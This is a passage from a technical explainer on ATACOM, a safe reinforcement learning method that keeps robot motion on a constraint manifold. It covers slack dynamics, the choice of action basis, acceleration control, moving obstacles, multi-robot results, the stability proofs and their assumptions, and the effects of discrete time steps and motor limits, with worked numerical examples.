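A good value of β also depends on the units of the constraint. For the air hockey task, Liu and colleagues used exponential slack with β = 2 for all 21 constraints, although some are in metres and others in radians. In the one-dimensional case, this value cuts the speed to 22% at a margin of 0.1, whether that margin is 10 cm of table or about 6 degrees of joint rotation.

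The factors apply in both directions, so they slow a retreat from the limit as much as an approach. If the joint is so close to the end of the rail that only the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ metres is left, then with β = 10 and a full command of 1 metre per second away from the end, it takes about 0.9 seconds to move back one centimetre. This is an improvement on the null-space projector from the first section, which would have locked the joint completely, but a policy that has strayed to a limit still gets little reward for trying to leave. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the slowdown for commands that lead away from a limit.

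### Keeping the meaning of an action steady

For the sliding joint, either of two opposite unit vectors, (α, −1)/√(1 + α²) or (−α, 1)/√(1 + α²), spans the null space. A positive action moves the joint towards the end of the rail with the first vector and away from it with the second. Standard routines for computing a null space use QR or singular value decomposition, and their output doesn't vary smoothly. They may return the first vector at one position and the second a few millimetres further on. With more joints there are more possible bases, because any rotation of a valid basis is also valid.

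The choice of basis doesn't affect safety, since every basis spans the same set of motions, but it matters a great deal for learning. The critic tends to give similar values to similar states and actions. If "+1" is the best action at one position and the worst at the next, the critic has to learn that jump from experience, and wherever it smooths over the jump, it gives the actor wrong values.

Some methods make the basis continuous by adjusting the one from the previous time step. Liu and colleagues reject these methods because the resulting basis depends on the path the robot took. The same action in the same state could then have different effects, so the replay buffer would hold contradictory records.

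The 2021 remedy was the reduced column echelon form, the result of Gaussian elimination on the columns of the basis. Elimination continues until each column has a leading 1 and every other entry in that row is zero. A matrix has only one such form, so the result no longer depends on the numerical routine. The actions are also easy to interpret, because each one sets the acceleration of one particular joint, and the remaining joints and slack variables follow. The echelon form also restores the joint's full range, whereas a unit basis vector can point mostly along a slack variable and leave the joint only a small part of that range.

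However, a unique basis can still change abruptly. For the sliding joint, the echelon form of (α, −1) is (1, −1/α), so the joint carries out the command at full speed however small the margin is, and the slack command grows to compensate. With α = 10μ and a unit command, u_μ is −10 at a margin of 1 cm and −100 at 1 mm. At zero margin, the form switches to (0, 1) and the joint stops suddenly. Using the echelon form therefore removes the gradual slowdown that the slack dynamics provide and violates the requirement that u_μ stay within a bound.

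For the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues adopted an algorithm that Werner Rheinboldt had published in 1988. It starts from any orthonormal basis B_u and looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings it as close as possible to a fixed reference frame T:

minimise ‖(B_u Q)ᵀ T − I‖ over Q, subject to QᵀQ = I.

This is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a direct solution. If B_uᵀT has the singular value decomposition VΣWᵀ, then Q = VWᵀ. Liu and colleagues choose T so that its columns are the robot's original commands, which keeps each action as close as possible to the corresponding joint's command. For the sliding joint, Q is a sign, always chosen to give (α, −1)/√(1 + α²).

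The two sliding joints from the earlier examples show the result with more than one action. The hand's position is q₁ + q₂, and the hand is 5 cm from the wall. With exponential slack and β = 10, α is 0.65 and J_u is [1 1 0.65]. If the policy outputs (0.4, 0.2), the joints move at (0.225, 0.025). ATACOM reduces the hand's speed from 0.6 to 0.25 but keeps the difference between the joint speeds at 0.2, because that difference doesn't affect the hand's position. Far from the wall, the command would go through unchanged. At the wall, it would become (0.1, −0.1), exactly what the null-space projector gives. ATACOM therefore changes smoothly from allowing free motion to acting as the projector as the hand approaches the wall.

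The quadratic program turned the proposals (0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0.3) and (1.4, 1.2) into the same motion. ATACOM turns them into three different motions, (0.225, 0.025), (0.267, 0.067) and (0.642, 0.442), which gives the learner more information. But ATACOM scales the approach speed without capping it, and the last of these motions sends the hand towards the wall at 1.08 metres per second from 5 cm away. The designer therefore has to limit the size of u as well as choose β. ATACOM also changes the retreat (−0.3, 0.1), which the quadratic program left almost unchanged, to (−0.242, 0.158), so the hand backs away at 0.083 metres per second instead of 0.2.

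With inequality constraints alone, the Procrustes basis varies continuously throughout the interior of the safe region. Every α is positive there, so a motion in the null space cannot consist of slack changes only, and the reference frame always determines a single best Q. This can fail with equality constraints. For example, if a point must stay on the unit circle and the reference is the x direction, the aligned tangent vector is (0.1, −0.995) just above (1, 0), at y = 0.1, but (0.1, 0.995) just below it, at y = −0.1. The same action therefore moves the point in opposite vertical directions. The echelon form has the same problem there. Using the anticlockwise direction as the reference would solve the problem for the circle, but on a sphere the hairy ball theorem rules out any smooth basis that covers the whole surface. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of reference for equality constraints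 to future work.

### What changed between 2021 and 2025

The 2021 version wrote an inequality constraint as k + ½μ² = 0. The square keeps the slack term nonnegative, so μ could take any value and needed no dynamics. Liu's talk uses a more general form, k + h(μ) = 0, with h(μ) = exp(μ) as its main example. Liu and colleagues say the 2025 formulation is mathematically equivalent to the earlier one, and that they made the change because explicit slack dynamics let them apply standard stability results from control theory.

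The two formulations match less closely for the squared slack than for the exponential one. If m = ½μ² is the margin, then ṁ = μμ̇ = √(2m) μ̇, so the 2021 version has α(m) = √(2m) in the new notation. This function is infinitely steep at zero, which the 2025 version does not allow. A margin of 2 cm corresponds to μ = 0.2, so if μ falls by 1 per second, the margin reaches zero after 0.2 seconds. For h(μ) = exp(μ), the same calculation gives α(m) = m, the linear function with β = 1, and the margin never reaches zero. The new formulation therefore excludes the squared slack, which the old one allowed, and adds β to adjust how early the robot slows down.

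The 2021 controller integrated the slack μ from one time step to the next, so μ could drift from the true margin, and an error-correction term had to bring it back at each step. The 2025 version instead measures the margin at each step, so it needs no correction in a safe state.

The controlled quantity also changed. The 2021 policy chose joint accelerations, because randomly sampled velocities would jump between steps in ways no physical arm can follow. A model of the arm's dynamics converted the accelerations into motor torques. Liu and colleagues assumed a perfect model in their simulations to keep tracking errors out of the results, and listed as a limitation that the method needs an accurate model or a good tracking controller. Their algorithm also clipped the accelerations to the joints' limits after computing them. Clipped accelerations may no longer be tangent to the manifold, so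 clipping could undo part of the guarantee.

According to Liu, the original method also required the robot to control every part of the state that appeared in a constraint, which excluded people and moving obstacles. An intermediate version from 2023 separated the state into a part that the robot controls and a part that it doesn't, and introduced the control-affine model. Since then, the commands can be any input the model takes, such as wheel speeds or joint velocities. In the 2025 air hockey experiments, the policy works with joint velocities, and a low-pass filter smooths its output to avoid the jumps. Because an acceleration has no immediate effect on position, a robot commanded by accelerations or torques still needs rewritten constraints, which the 2021 paper called viability constraints.

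## Acceleration control, moving obstacles and required contact

ATACOM relies on commands that immediately change the safety margin, which acceleration commands do not do. Liu and colleagues (2025) show that the basic method therefore fails to protect acceleration-controlled robots, and they fix this by rewriting the constraint.

### Braking in time

With acceleration control, the joint's state consists of its position s and its velocity ṡ, and the command u_s enters only the second line of the model:

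d/dt [s ; ṡ] = [ṡ ; 0] + [0 ; 1] u_s.

The constraint function k = s depends only on the position, so its Jacobian is [1 0]. The product J_G = J_k G, which measures how strongly the commands affect the constraint, is therefore zero. This leaves J_u = [0 α], whose null space contains every acceleration, so the tangential term passes the policy's commands to the motor unchanged.

The constraint drift is now the joint's own velocity, and only the slack command can compensate for it. If the joint moves towards its limit at 0.5 metres per second and α = 10μ, u_μ must be −0.5 when the joint is 10 cm from the limit and −50 when it is 1 mm away. At the end of the rail α is zero, so no command satisfies the equation and the joint hits the stop at whatever speed the policy has given it.

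Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had suggested in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, the intermediate version of ATACOM, that one could handle acceleration control by adding the velocity to the state. That is not enough, because the constraint has to include the velocity too. The 2025 paper replaces k(s) ≤ 0 with

k* = ζ(k) + k̇ ≤ 0,

where ζ is an increasing function with ζ(0) = 0. An acceleration changes k̇ immediately, so J_G is no longer zero. Choosing ζ(k) = k/K and multiplying by K gives k + K k̇ ≤ 0. This is the viability constraint from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, which writes it as g + Kġ ≤ 0. K is a time in seconds here, not the number of constraints.

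The constraint limits the approach speed to the margin divided by K. The hierarchical controllers used the same limit, with β = 1/K, but they commanded velocities, so they could impose it immediately. A robot commanded by accelerations must slow down beforehand.

With a margin of 0.1 metres and K = 0.2 seconds, the joint may approach the end of the rail at up to 0.5 metres per second. If it moves exactly at this limit, its speed must fall in proportion to the margin, which here means braking at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 metres per second squared. ATACOM produces this braking through the drift compensation. The drift of k* is k̇/K = 2.5, and because the slack is zero at the limit, the whole compensation goes to the motor. Below the limit, the slack is the speed the joint could still add, and the braking sets in gradually as the slack shrinks.

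The motor must be able to supply this deceleration. Stopping from 0.5 metres per second within 0.1 metres requires at least v²/(2 × 0.1), or 1.25 metres per second squared. A motor that can brake at 2 metres per second squared briefly violates the new constraint but, at full braking, still stops the joint 3.75 cm short of the end. With a motor that can only brake at 1, the joint overshoots the end by 2.5 cm.

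The required braking is v/K, so it is greatest at top speed. For one joint, K should be at least its top speed divided by its guaranteed deceleration. If these are 1 metre per second and 2.5 metres per second squared, K is at least 0.4 seconds. With K at 0.4 seconds, the joint can approach at no more than 0.25 metres per second when it is 10 cm from the end of its travel. Choosing K for a whole arm is harder, because the available braking depends on the arm's posture, its load and the motor effort needed to satisfy the other constraints. Liu and colleagues say that constructing constraints that respect actuator limits is an open problem.

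The 2021 experiments used cautious values. In a simulated air hockey task with a three-joint arm, K was 0.5 seconds for the edges of the table, which allowed an approach speed of at most 0.2 metres per second at 10 cm from an edge. A separate limit on joint speed reduced the maximum acceleration as a joint neared its top speed. In a task with a top speed of 1 and an acceleration limit of 10, a point moving at 0.9 could accelerate at no more than 2, and a point moving faster than 1 had to slow down.

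### People and other moving obstacles

A constraint can depend on where a person is, but the robot has no command that moves the person. The extended method therefore splits the state into a part q that the robot controls directly, such as its joint positions, and a part z that it does not, such as the position of a person or another vehicle. It needs a control-affine model only for q. The constraint becomes k(q, z) ≤ 0, and with J_q and J_z for its Jacobians with respect to the two parts, the drift is

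ψ = J_q f + J_z ż.

The second term is the rate at which the obstacle's motion alone uses up the margin. The rest of the controller stays the same, with J_u = [J_q G  A].

If a robot's hand must stay at least 20 cm away from a person's hand, k is 0.2 minus the distance between them in metres. A person reaching towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second adds 0.3 to the drift. As with the conveyor belt in the earlier example, the slack absorbs most of this addition when the robot is far from the limit, and at the limit the robot backs away at 0.3 metres per second.

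The controller needs the person's current velocity, which it can estimate from successive position measurements, but it doesn't need to predict where the person is going. If it treats the person as stationary, it doesn't compensate for their motion until the margin is already gone, and in simulation this led to many more collisions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues represented the shape of the human body with a learned distance function and located it with motion capture, and they list perfect perception among the method's requirements. Even with perfect perception, the robot can't avoid a person who approaches faster than it can retreat.

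An appendix to the 2021 paper combines moving obstacles with acceleration control. The viability constraint then limits the closing speed between the robot and the obstacle. At a margin of 0.1 metres with K = 0.2 seconds, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, so the robot may approach at 0.2 if a person is approaching at 0.3, but must already be retreating at 0.3 if the person is approaching at 0.8. The derivation sets the obstacle's acceleration to zero, so the controller accounts for a sudden lunge only after the measured velocity changes. In a preliminary simulation with four randomly moving obstacles, small violations occurred when the obstacles trapped the robot in a corner and no safe command existed.

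The drift is negative when an obstacle moves away. The basic formula compensates for this too, so the robot follows the obstacle. If a person withdraws at 0.3 metres per second, the margin is 10 cm and α = 10μ, the compensation moves the robot's hand after the person at 0.15 metres per second. At zero margin, the hand follows at the full 0.3 metres per second.

Liu and colleagues prevent this by clipping the drift:

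ψ̂ = max(ψ, 0).

Clipping doesn't make the robot less safe, because the true margin grows faster than the slack and ATACOM recalculates the slack at the next time step. In the paper's illustration, a robot with a constant command to move right meets an obstacle crossing its path diagonally. With clipping, the robot dodges and soon resumes its original direction, whereas without clipping it follows the obstacle.

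Magliano and colleagues apply the same one-sided idea to the policy's commands. After compensating for the drift, they compute J_G u for each constraint to check whether the command would raise the constraint's value. They then leave out the constraints whose values would fall and compute the tangent basis from the rest.

### Keeping a tool on a surface

Wiping a table or sliding an air hockey mallet across it requires the tool to stay at one height. This is an equality constraint, l(s) = 0, and it has no margin and so no slack variable. ATACOM adds it as an extra row:

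J_u = [ J_k G  A ; J_l G  0 ],

where J_l is the Jacobian of l. Drift clipping has no place in this row, because drift in either direction takes the tool off the surface. The robot must also be able to correct the height at any time, so J_l G needs full row rank on the surface and near it.

Each equality constraint removes one dimension from exploration. In the 2021 simulation with a KUKA arm, the learning method controlled six joints while a separate controller kept the mallet upright. The equality constraint on the mallet's height left the policy with five numbers to choose. In a simpler task, a point had to move along a circle, and the policy chose one number instead of the usual two. The 2025 air hockey experiments instead limited the mallet's height with two inequalities, an upper and a lower bound, so the policy kept all seven dimensions and had to learn to move within a thin layer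 above the table.

Under acceleration control, the equality constraint becomes l + K l̇ = 0, which fixes the speed, whereas the inequality only limits it. The 2021 simulations used K = 0.1 seconds, so a mallet 1 cm too high had to descend at 10 cm per second.

A correct height does not guarantee correct contact. *Manifold Generative Annealing for Contact Constraint-aware Impedance Control with Reinforcement Learning Prior* (He, Qi and Liu, 2026) points out that in compliant contact a displacement command may produce force or deformation. Suppose the real table is 1 mm higher than modelled, and the contact gives way by 1 mm for every 10 newtons. The tool then presses with 10 newtons even though its computed height is correct. The 2021 simulation could not show such errors because Liu and colleagues had switched off collisions between the robot and the table to check that the controller alone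 was holding the height.

Sphere-like surfaces cause a different problem, which affects learning. By the hairy ball theorem, every continuous field of tangent vectors on a sphere is zero somewhere. A basis vector can never be zero, so no basis can vary continuously over the whole sphere. If a tool is polishing a ball and its first action is "move east", that action is undefined at the poles. At two points a few millimetres apart, on opposite sides of a pole, the same action moves the tool in opposite directions. Both motions stay on the surface, but the critic has to learn an abrupt change in what the action does.

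Flat tables, cylinders and any part of a sphere that leaves out at least one point have smooth bases. Magliano and colleagues consider the full sphere an edge case that most robots never encounter or can avoid by design. This is plausible for a tool that works on one side of an object. But a badly chosen reference frame can cause the same jump on a surface that has a smooth basis, as it did on the circle.

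Liu, Zhang and colleagues had constructed the tangent directions differently, by projecting each of the robot's original command directions onto the tangent space. The projection varies continuously wherever the constraint Jacobian has full rank. On a sphere, it would turn three commands, for x, y and z, into motions along the surface without jumps. But the policy would then choose three numbers for a two-dimensional motion, so the method would no longer reduce the number of action dimensions, and many choices would have the same effect.

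### Several robots at once

Other robots are also moving obstacles, but they can run the same safety method. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) uses this. A learned policy gives each robot a nearby target position every eight time steps. A fixed controller steers towards the target, and ATACOM's formula converts its commands into safe ones. The robots train together, but afterwards each acts on its own observations. Only the policy learns, so the same targets in the same situation have the same effect throughout training.

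Each robot i has one constraint for each of its three nearest neighbours j, which may be robots or obstacles:

k_ij = (r_ij + δ_ij)² − ‖p_i − p_j‖² ≤ 0, with δ_ij = d₀ + v²/(2a_ij).

p_i and p_j are the positions, r_ij is the smallest safe distance, and d₀ is a fixed buffer. The last term is the braking distance at closing speed v. With 10 cm left for braking at 2.5 m/s², this allows a speed of 0.71 m/s, compared with 0.5 m/s under the viability constraint with K = 0.2. For two robots, a_ij is twice the deceleration one robot can supply, so the margin is long enough only if both brake.

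The neighbours' motion enters each robot's drift. Guo and colleagues prove that if every robot starts in a safe state and cancels its drift exactly, each one keeps its own constraints and no pair collides. They require each robot to observe its neighbours' positions and velocities. These observations are not enough for robots commanded by accelerations, because the margin depends on speed and the drift therefore also contains the neighbours' accelerations, which the neighbours are choosing at the same moment. A second problem occurs at zero closing speed, where the term v²/(2a_ij) has zero slope, so J_G is zero again for two robots that have stopped at the edge of their margin.

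The experiments covered six simulated tasks, four in two dimensions and two with drones. Guo and colleagues trained with three robots and three obstacles, or six obstacles in the drone tasks. They also tested the fixed controller, which heads straight for the goals, with and without ATACOM. Each cell in the table lists the percentage of robots that stayed safe for the whole episode, then the percentage that also reached a goal.

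| Task | Fixed controller | With ATACOM | With ATACOM and learned targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Reach assigned goals | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| Form a line | 33.3 / 33.1 | 96.9 / 48.2 | 99.7 / 85.8 |
| Assigned goals, bicycle steering | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Simplified drones | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |
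| Realistic quadrotors | 74.2 / 74.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 99.2 |

ATACOM accounts for most of the gain in safety, but robots that use it without learned targets often block one another. With bicycle steering, it lowered the share of robots that reached their goals. Learned targets fixed much of this, except in the task with assigned goals, where they added only one percentage point. They also made the robots slightly safer in every task, which could not have happened if the conditions of the proof had held, because the choice of targets would then not affect safety.

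At a safe rate of 98.6%, about one robot in seventy breaks a constraint during an episode, so with three robots, up to about 4% of episodes contain a violation. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to four causes. The controller acts in discrete time steps. Each robot ignores everything beyond its three nearest neighbours, and a newly included neighbour may already be too close. More constraints can be active at once than the robot has commands. Estimates of the neighbours' motion contain errors.

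The safe rate was close to 100% from the start of training, while the learning-based methods in the comparison were unsafe until their networks had improved. It also stayed close to 100% when Guo and colleagues tested the trained policies with up to 21 robots or obstacles on a map of the same size, while the other methods often failed.

Training was about 14 times faster than with a controller that solves a quadratic program at every step. On one graphics processor, 200,000 iterations would take an estimated 9.4 hours instead of 136.8. All these results come from simulation, and the constraints cover only collisions with other robots and obstacles. Guo and colleagues consider the system less suitable for manipulation with a lot of contact or for carrying objects.

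## What has been proved and under which assumptions

Guo and colleagues proved that their robots would keep every constraint, yet some simulated robots broke them, because the simulation did not meet all the conditions of the proof. The theory of ATACOM for a single robot has similar conditions. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues prove four results:

- The safe combinations of states and slack variables form a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the robot's state.
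- A robot that starts on this surface stays on it, and a robot that starts near it approaches it.
- This remains true when a random policy switches to a new action at every time step.
- If the error in the robot model is bounded, the violations are bounded too.

The proofs treat time as continuous and assume that the motors can carry out whatever the controller computes. No real robot meets these conditions exactly, but one can often calculate the size of the resulting violation.

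### The surface

In symbols, the surface is

M = {(s, μ) : k(s) + μ = 0 and μ ≥ 0}.

Each safe state s corresponds to exactly one point of M, the one with μ = −k(s). The proof that M has S dimensions uses the rank argument from the derivation of ATACOM, which is that the Jacobian [J_k I] has rank K everywhere because it contains an identity block.

This argument leaves out the condition μ ≥ 0, which can matter. For k(s) = s², the equation s² + μ = 0 describes a parabola, but μ is nonnegative only at its highest point, (0, 0). The only safe state is therefore s = 0, and a robot that starts there can never move. Liu and colleagues later exclude such cases by assuming that the rows of J_G = J_k G for the active constraints (those exactly at their limits) are linearly independent. The assumption fails here because the gradient 2s is zero at s = 0.

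### Staying on the surface and returning to it

The second result rests on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction and never increases. Liu and colleagues use

V = ½cᵀc,

which is zero on the surface and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

V̇ = cᵀċ = cᵀ(ψ + J_u [u_s ; u_μ]).

With the ATACOM controller, the drift and the tangential term drop out as before, and only the contraction term is left:

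V̇ = −λ cᵀJ_u J_u†c.

The matrix J_u J_u† is an orthogonal projection, which replaces a vector with the nearest vector in a subspace (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*). V̇ is therefore −λ times the squared length of the projected error, so it cannot be positive.

On the surface, c is zero, so ċ is also zero and the robot stays there. The slack cannot become negative, so k = −μ ≤ 0 at all later times. This holds for any action u the policy chooses, which makes it the most useful part of the theory for safe exploration.

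Away from the surface, V̇ ≤ 0 means that the error cannot grow, but the robot could still get stuck at some positive error. Liu and colleagues address this with LaSalle's invariance principle, which states that in a bounded region the system cannot leave, every trajectory approaches the largest set on which V̇ is zero and which the system never leaves once inside. V̇ is zero only where J_uᵀc = 0. Liu and colleagues therefore consider only starting points with V ≤ η, where η is small enough that J_uᵀc = 0 only on the surface. The robot approaches the surface from every such starting point.

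When J_u has full row rank, the error shrinks gradually, in proportion to e^(−λt). With λ = 10 per second, a joint that starts 1 cm past its limit is still 3.7 mm past it after 0.1 seconds and 1 mm past it after 0.23 seconds, which is about a dozen time steps at 50 steps a second. A robot that starts in an unsafe state, or that someone pushes into one, can therefore remain unsafe for a while even when every assumption holds.

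### Where the correction vanishes

The limit on V is necessary because at some unsafe states the contraction term is zero. Liu and colleagues call these points the singular set and illustrate them with

k(s) = 1 − s² ≤ 0

for a robot that moves along a line with ṡ = u_s. The robot must stay at least one metre from the origin, on either side. Its gradient is −2s, which is zero at s = 0, the centre of the forbidden zone. The violation is largest there, but both ways out are equally good and the gradient favours neither. If the policy also commands no motion, the robot stays where it is.

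At this point c = 1, so V = ½ and the starting region must satisfy η < ½. (The paper gives the value as 1, which does not match its own definition of V.) With zero slack, this region includes every other position in the forbidden zone, but the theorem is of little practical use near the centre. The contraction term there is λ(1 − s²)/(2s). With λ = 10, this is about 50 metres per second at s = 0.1 and about 500 at s = 0.01, but is zero at s = 0. A real motor would saturate long before reaching these speeds, though it would still push in the right direction. At s = 0 the policy's command passes through unchanged, so an exploring robot would soon leave the exact centre.

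A second example, k(s) = s² − 1, has a singular point at s = 0 with zero slack. That state is safe, and c is nonzero there only because the slack does not match the true margin. The 2025 algorithm avoids the problem by setting the slack to the measured margin at every step.

### Errors in the robot model

For the disturbance result, Liu and colleagues add an unknown term ε to the model:

ṡ = f(s) + G(s) u_s + ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ ω.

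It can stand for a gust of wind, friction or a motor that does not quite follow its command. The disturbance changes the constraints at a rate of J_k ε. If η_J is an upper bound on the norm of J_k and J_u has full row rank, then

V̇ ≤ −λ‖c‖² + η_J ω‖c‖ = −‖c‖(λ‖c‖ − η_J ω).

The right side is negative whenever ‖c‖ is larger than η_J ω/λ, so the error shrinks until it reaches that size. For a constraint with a gradient norm of 1, a disturbance of 0.05 metres per second and λ = 10 per second, the bound is 0.05/10 = 0.005 metres, or 5 mm. Because k = c − μ and μ is not negative, the violation cannot exceed 5 mm either. A joint that starts at its limit under a constant full disturbance is 3.2 mm past the limit after a tenth of a second and then approaches 5 mm.

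With several constraints, η_J is the norm of the whole Jacobian, and the bound can become needlessly loose. For 21 constraints with gradients of norm 1, η_J could be as large as √21, which would raise the bound from 5 mm to 23 mm. But when the Jacobian has full row rank, each error follows its own equation, ċᵢ = −λcᵢ + ∇kᵢ·ε, so the 5 mm bound still applies to each constraint separately.

The disturbance can also depend on the command. If the controller commands a joint to move at 1.5 metres per second and the motor can reach only 1, then ω is 0.5 and the bound grows to 5 cm. An overestimated speed limit led to violations in this way in simulated air hockey.

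An error in the constraint function, such as a wrong table height, does not appear in ε, so no value of λ can correct it. The guarantee assumes a perfect model and perfect constraints, as Magliano and colleagues state for their version of ATACOM.

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite ω covers it. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ROSCOM*, treat noise in the observed constraint values and tighten each limit so that it holds with a chosen probability p. If the noise has mean m and standard deviation σ, the robot must satisfy

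k ≤ −Φ⁻¹(p)σ − m,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With zero mean, a standard deviation of 2 mm and p = 99%, the extra margin is 4.7 mm. Their more cautious rule requires the average over the worst 1% of cases to be safe, and the margin becomes 5.3 mm. Both rules concern a single time step. A robot that stays right at the 4.7 mm margin, with independent noise at 50 steps a second, would still exceed the true limit about once every two seconds.

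### Random actions and discrete time steps

The standard form of LaSalle's principle requires the controller to vary smoothly with the state, and a random policy does not. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the robot as a switched system, in which each sampled action sets the dynamics until the next one is sampled. The same V can be used for all of these dynamics because V̇ does not depend on u. They use Bacciotti and Mazzi's (2005) extension of the principle, which requires a minimum time between switches. Any controller that runs at a fixed rate meets this requirement. *An extension of LaSalle's invariance principle for switched systems* (Mancilla-Aguilar and Garcia, 2006) requires only a positive average time between switches.

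The theorem as stated covers finitely many systems, but a Gaussian policy can take infinitely many actions. This gap does not matter when J_u has full row rank, because then ċ = −λc for every action, and LaSalle's principle is not needed to show that the error shrinks.

A more serious gap is that the proof holds the policy's output u constant during a time step but assumes that ATACOM keeps recalculating the motor command u_s as the robot moves. A digital controller calculates u_s only once per step, so by the end of the step the robot has moved and the command is no longer tangent to the surface.

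Suppose a tool moves around a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres at 1 metre per second, and the controller runs at 50 steps a second. In one step the tool travels 2 cm along the tangent. Its new distance from the centre is

√(0.5² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.5004 metres,

so it has left the circle by 0.4 mm. In general the error is about v²Δt²/(2r), with v the speed, Δt the length of a step and r the radius. Doubling the control rate reduces the error per step to a quarter but also doubles the number of steps. Without any correction, the tool would be about 20 mm off the circle after one second at 50 steps a second, and about 10 mm off at 100.

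Physics simulators also drift from their constraints. *A numerical method for suspensions of articulated bodies in viscous flows* (2021) measured this drift in a simulated shell with 42 parts and 60 links. Although the velocities obeyed the constraints exactly, the error after one step grew with the square of the step length. *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025) calls such drift inevitable unless the integration method satisfies every constraint exactly at each step. It recommends constraint stabilization, a correction much like ATACOM's contraction term.

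The tangential step moves outward from the circle, which is unsafe if the tool must stay inside it, but takes the robot away from the obstacle if the circle is the edge of a round obstacle. This part of the error therefore helped the robot avoid collisions when Liu and colleagues compared slack functions around a round obstacle and saw none.

The contraction term can reduce the drift but cannot remove it. In each step it removes a fraction λΔt of the existing error e, and the motion adds a new error δ:

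e_new = (1 − λΔt) e + δ.

With λ = 10 and 50 steps a second, each correction removes a fifth of the error. The tool settles 2 mm from the circle, where each correction removes 0.4 mm. A larger λ reduces the lasting error up to a point. The table shows the largest lasting error if each step can add as much as 0.4 mm in either direction.

| λ (per second) | Share of the old error left after a step | Largest lasting error |
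|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2 mm |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.8 mm |
| 50 | 0 | 0.4 mm |
| 75 | −0.5 | 0.8 mm |
| 90 | −0.8 | 2 mm |
| 120 | −1.4 | grows without limit |

At λ = 50, each correction removes the previous error, but the tool's motion during that step adds a new error of 0.4 mm. Above 50, the controller overcorrects and the tool swings from one side of the circle to the other. At 100 the swings no longer shrink, and above 100 they grow. A model error adds to the drift in the same way. A disturbance of 0.05 metres per second moves the robot by 1 mm in each step, and the controller cannot react before the next measurement. Reducing the error further therefore requires a higher control rate or slower motion. Liu and colleagues list the need for a high control rate as a limitation and leave a discrete-time version to future work.

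*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that discrete-time designs guarantee safety only when the controller updates, so the robot can still break a constraint between updates. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) extends the guarantee to the time between updates for barrier functions. Its condition on the margin at the next update includes a buffer proportional to the step length. If the margin can change by at most 1 metre per second, the buffer at 50 steps a second is 2 cm. This is fifty times the drift on the circle because the buffer has to cover motion straight towards the limit.

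### What the constraints must look like

Every constraint function must have a continuous gradient. If a robot drives between two posts and its constraint uses the distance to the nearer post, the gradient suddenly reverses direction halfway between them, where the nearer post changes. Writing one constraint for each post solves the problem. For more complicated shapes, Liu and colleagues suggest smooth approximations such as neural networks, but the approximation error then becomes an error in k, which the disturbance bound does not cover. With acceleration control, the gradient must also be differentiable, because the rewritten constraint contains k̇.

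The assumption about independent rows also limits how many constraints can be active at once. A robot in the plane has two velocity commands, so the assumption rules out being at the edge of three constraints at the same time. The seven-joint air hockey arm has 21 constraints, but many of them cannot be active at once, such as a joint's upper and lower limits.

Magliano and colleagues write that in many practical situations the assumption means having no more active constraints than commands. The two sliding joints on one rail show that counting constraints and commands is not always enough. If the hand is between a wall and a box and touches both, there are two active constraints and two commands, but the rows of J_G are [1 1] and [−1 −1], which are not independent. If the box then moves towards the wall at 0.3 metres per second, the first constraint requires the hand to stay where it is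 and the second requires it to move away from the box at 0.3 metres per second. The pseudoinverse returns the least-squares compromise, so the hand moves towards the wall at 0.15 metres per second and violates both limits at equal rates. Because the two violations stay equal, their corrections cancel and the contraction term is zero. The hand is in the singular set and stays squeezed even if the box stops.

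### What the motors must be able to do

The attraction theorem assumes that some command within the motor limits satisfies ψ + J_u[u_s ; u_μ] = 0. If the rows of J_u are independent, a solution exists, but it may exceed those limits. For example, a robot at the tip of a wedge-shaped gap has two independent constraints. If the walls meet at 10 degrees and each advances at 0.1 metres per second, the robot has to back out at 0.1/sin 5°, or 1.15 metres per second.

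Even when a suitable command exists, the controller may not choose it. Suppose the hand on the rail is at the limit of a constraint and an obstacle approaches at 0.3 metres per second. The pseudoinverse splits the retreat equally, assigning 0.15 to each joint. If joint 1 can move at only 0.1 and joint 2 at 0.3, the motors deliver 0.1 and 0.15, and the gap closes at 0.05 metres per second. Speeds of 0.1 and 0.2 would have been safe. The proof uses the controller's own output, so the theorem should require that output to be within the limits, which is stricter than its current condition.

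Safety also depends on how the robot enforces its joint speed limits. Suppose the hand is at the wall, nothing else is moving, and ATACOM commands joint velocities of (−0.3, 0.3), which keep the hand still. If joint 1 can move at only 0.2 and the robot clips each joint separately, the command becomes (−0.2, 0.3) and the hand moves into the wall at 0.1 metres per second. Scaling the whole command to (−0.2, 0.2) keeps it tangent to the constraint. This works for a velocity-controlled robot among fixed obstacles, but scaling would also slow a retreat from a moving obstacle.

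A joint's acceleration limit can change with its speed, because the faster the motor turns, the less of its limited voltage is left to accelerate the joint. *VRA* (2026) notes that earlier methods often use acceleration limits that ignore the robot's state, and it derives limits that the motors can achieve.

### A safe state with no safe way forward

A robot can satisfy every constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating one later. Suppose an acceleration-controlled joint is 10 cm from the end of its rail, approaching it at 1 metre per second, and can decelerate at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared. Its current state satisfies the constraint k, but it needs 20 cm to stop, so even at full braking it will hit the end at 0.7 metres per second.

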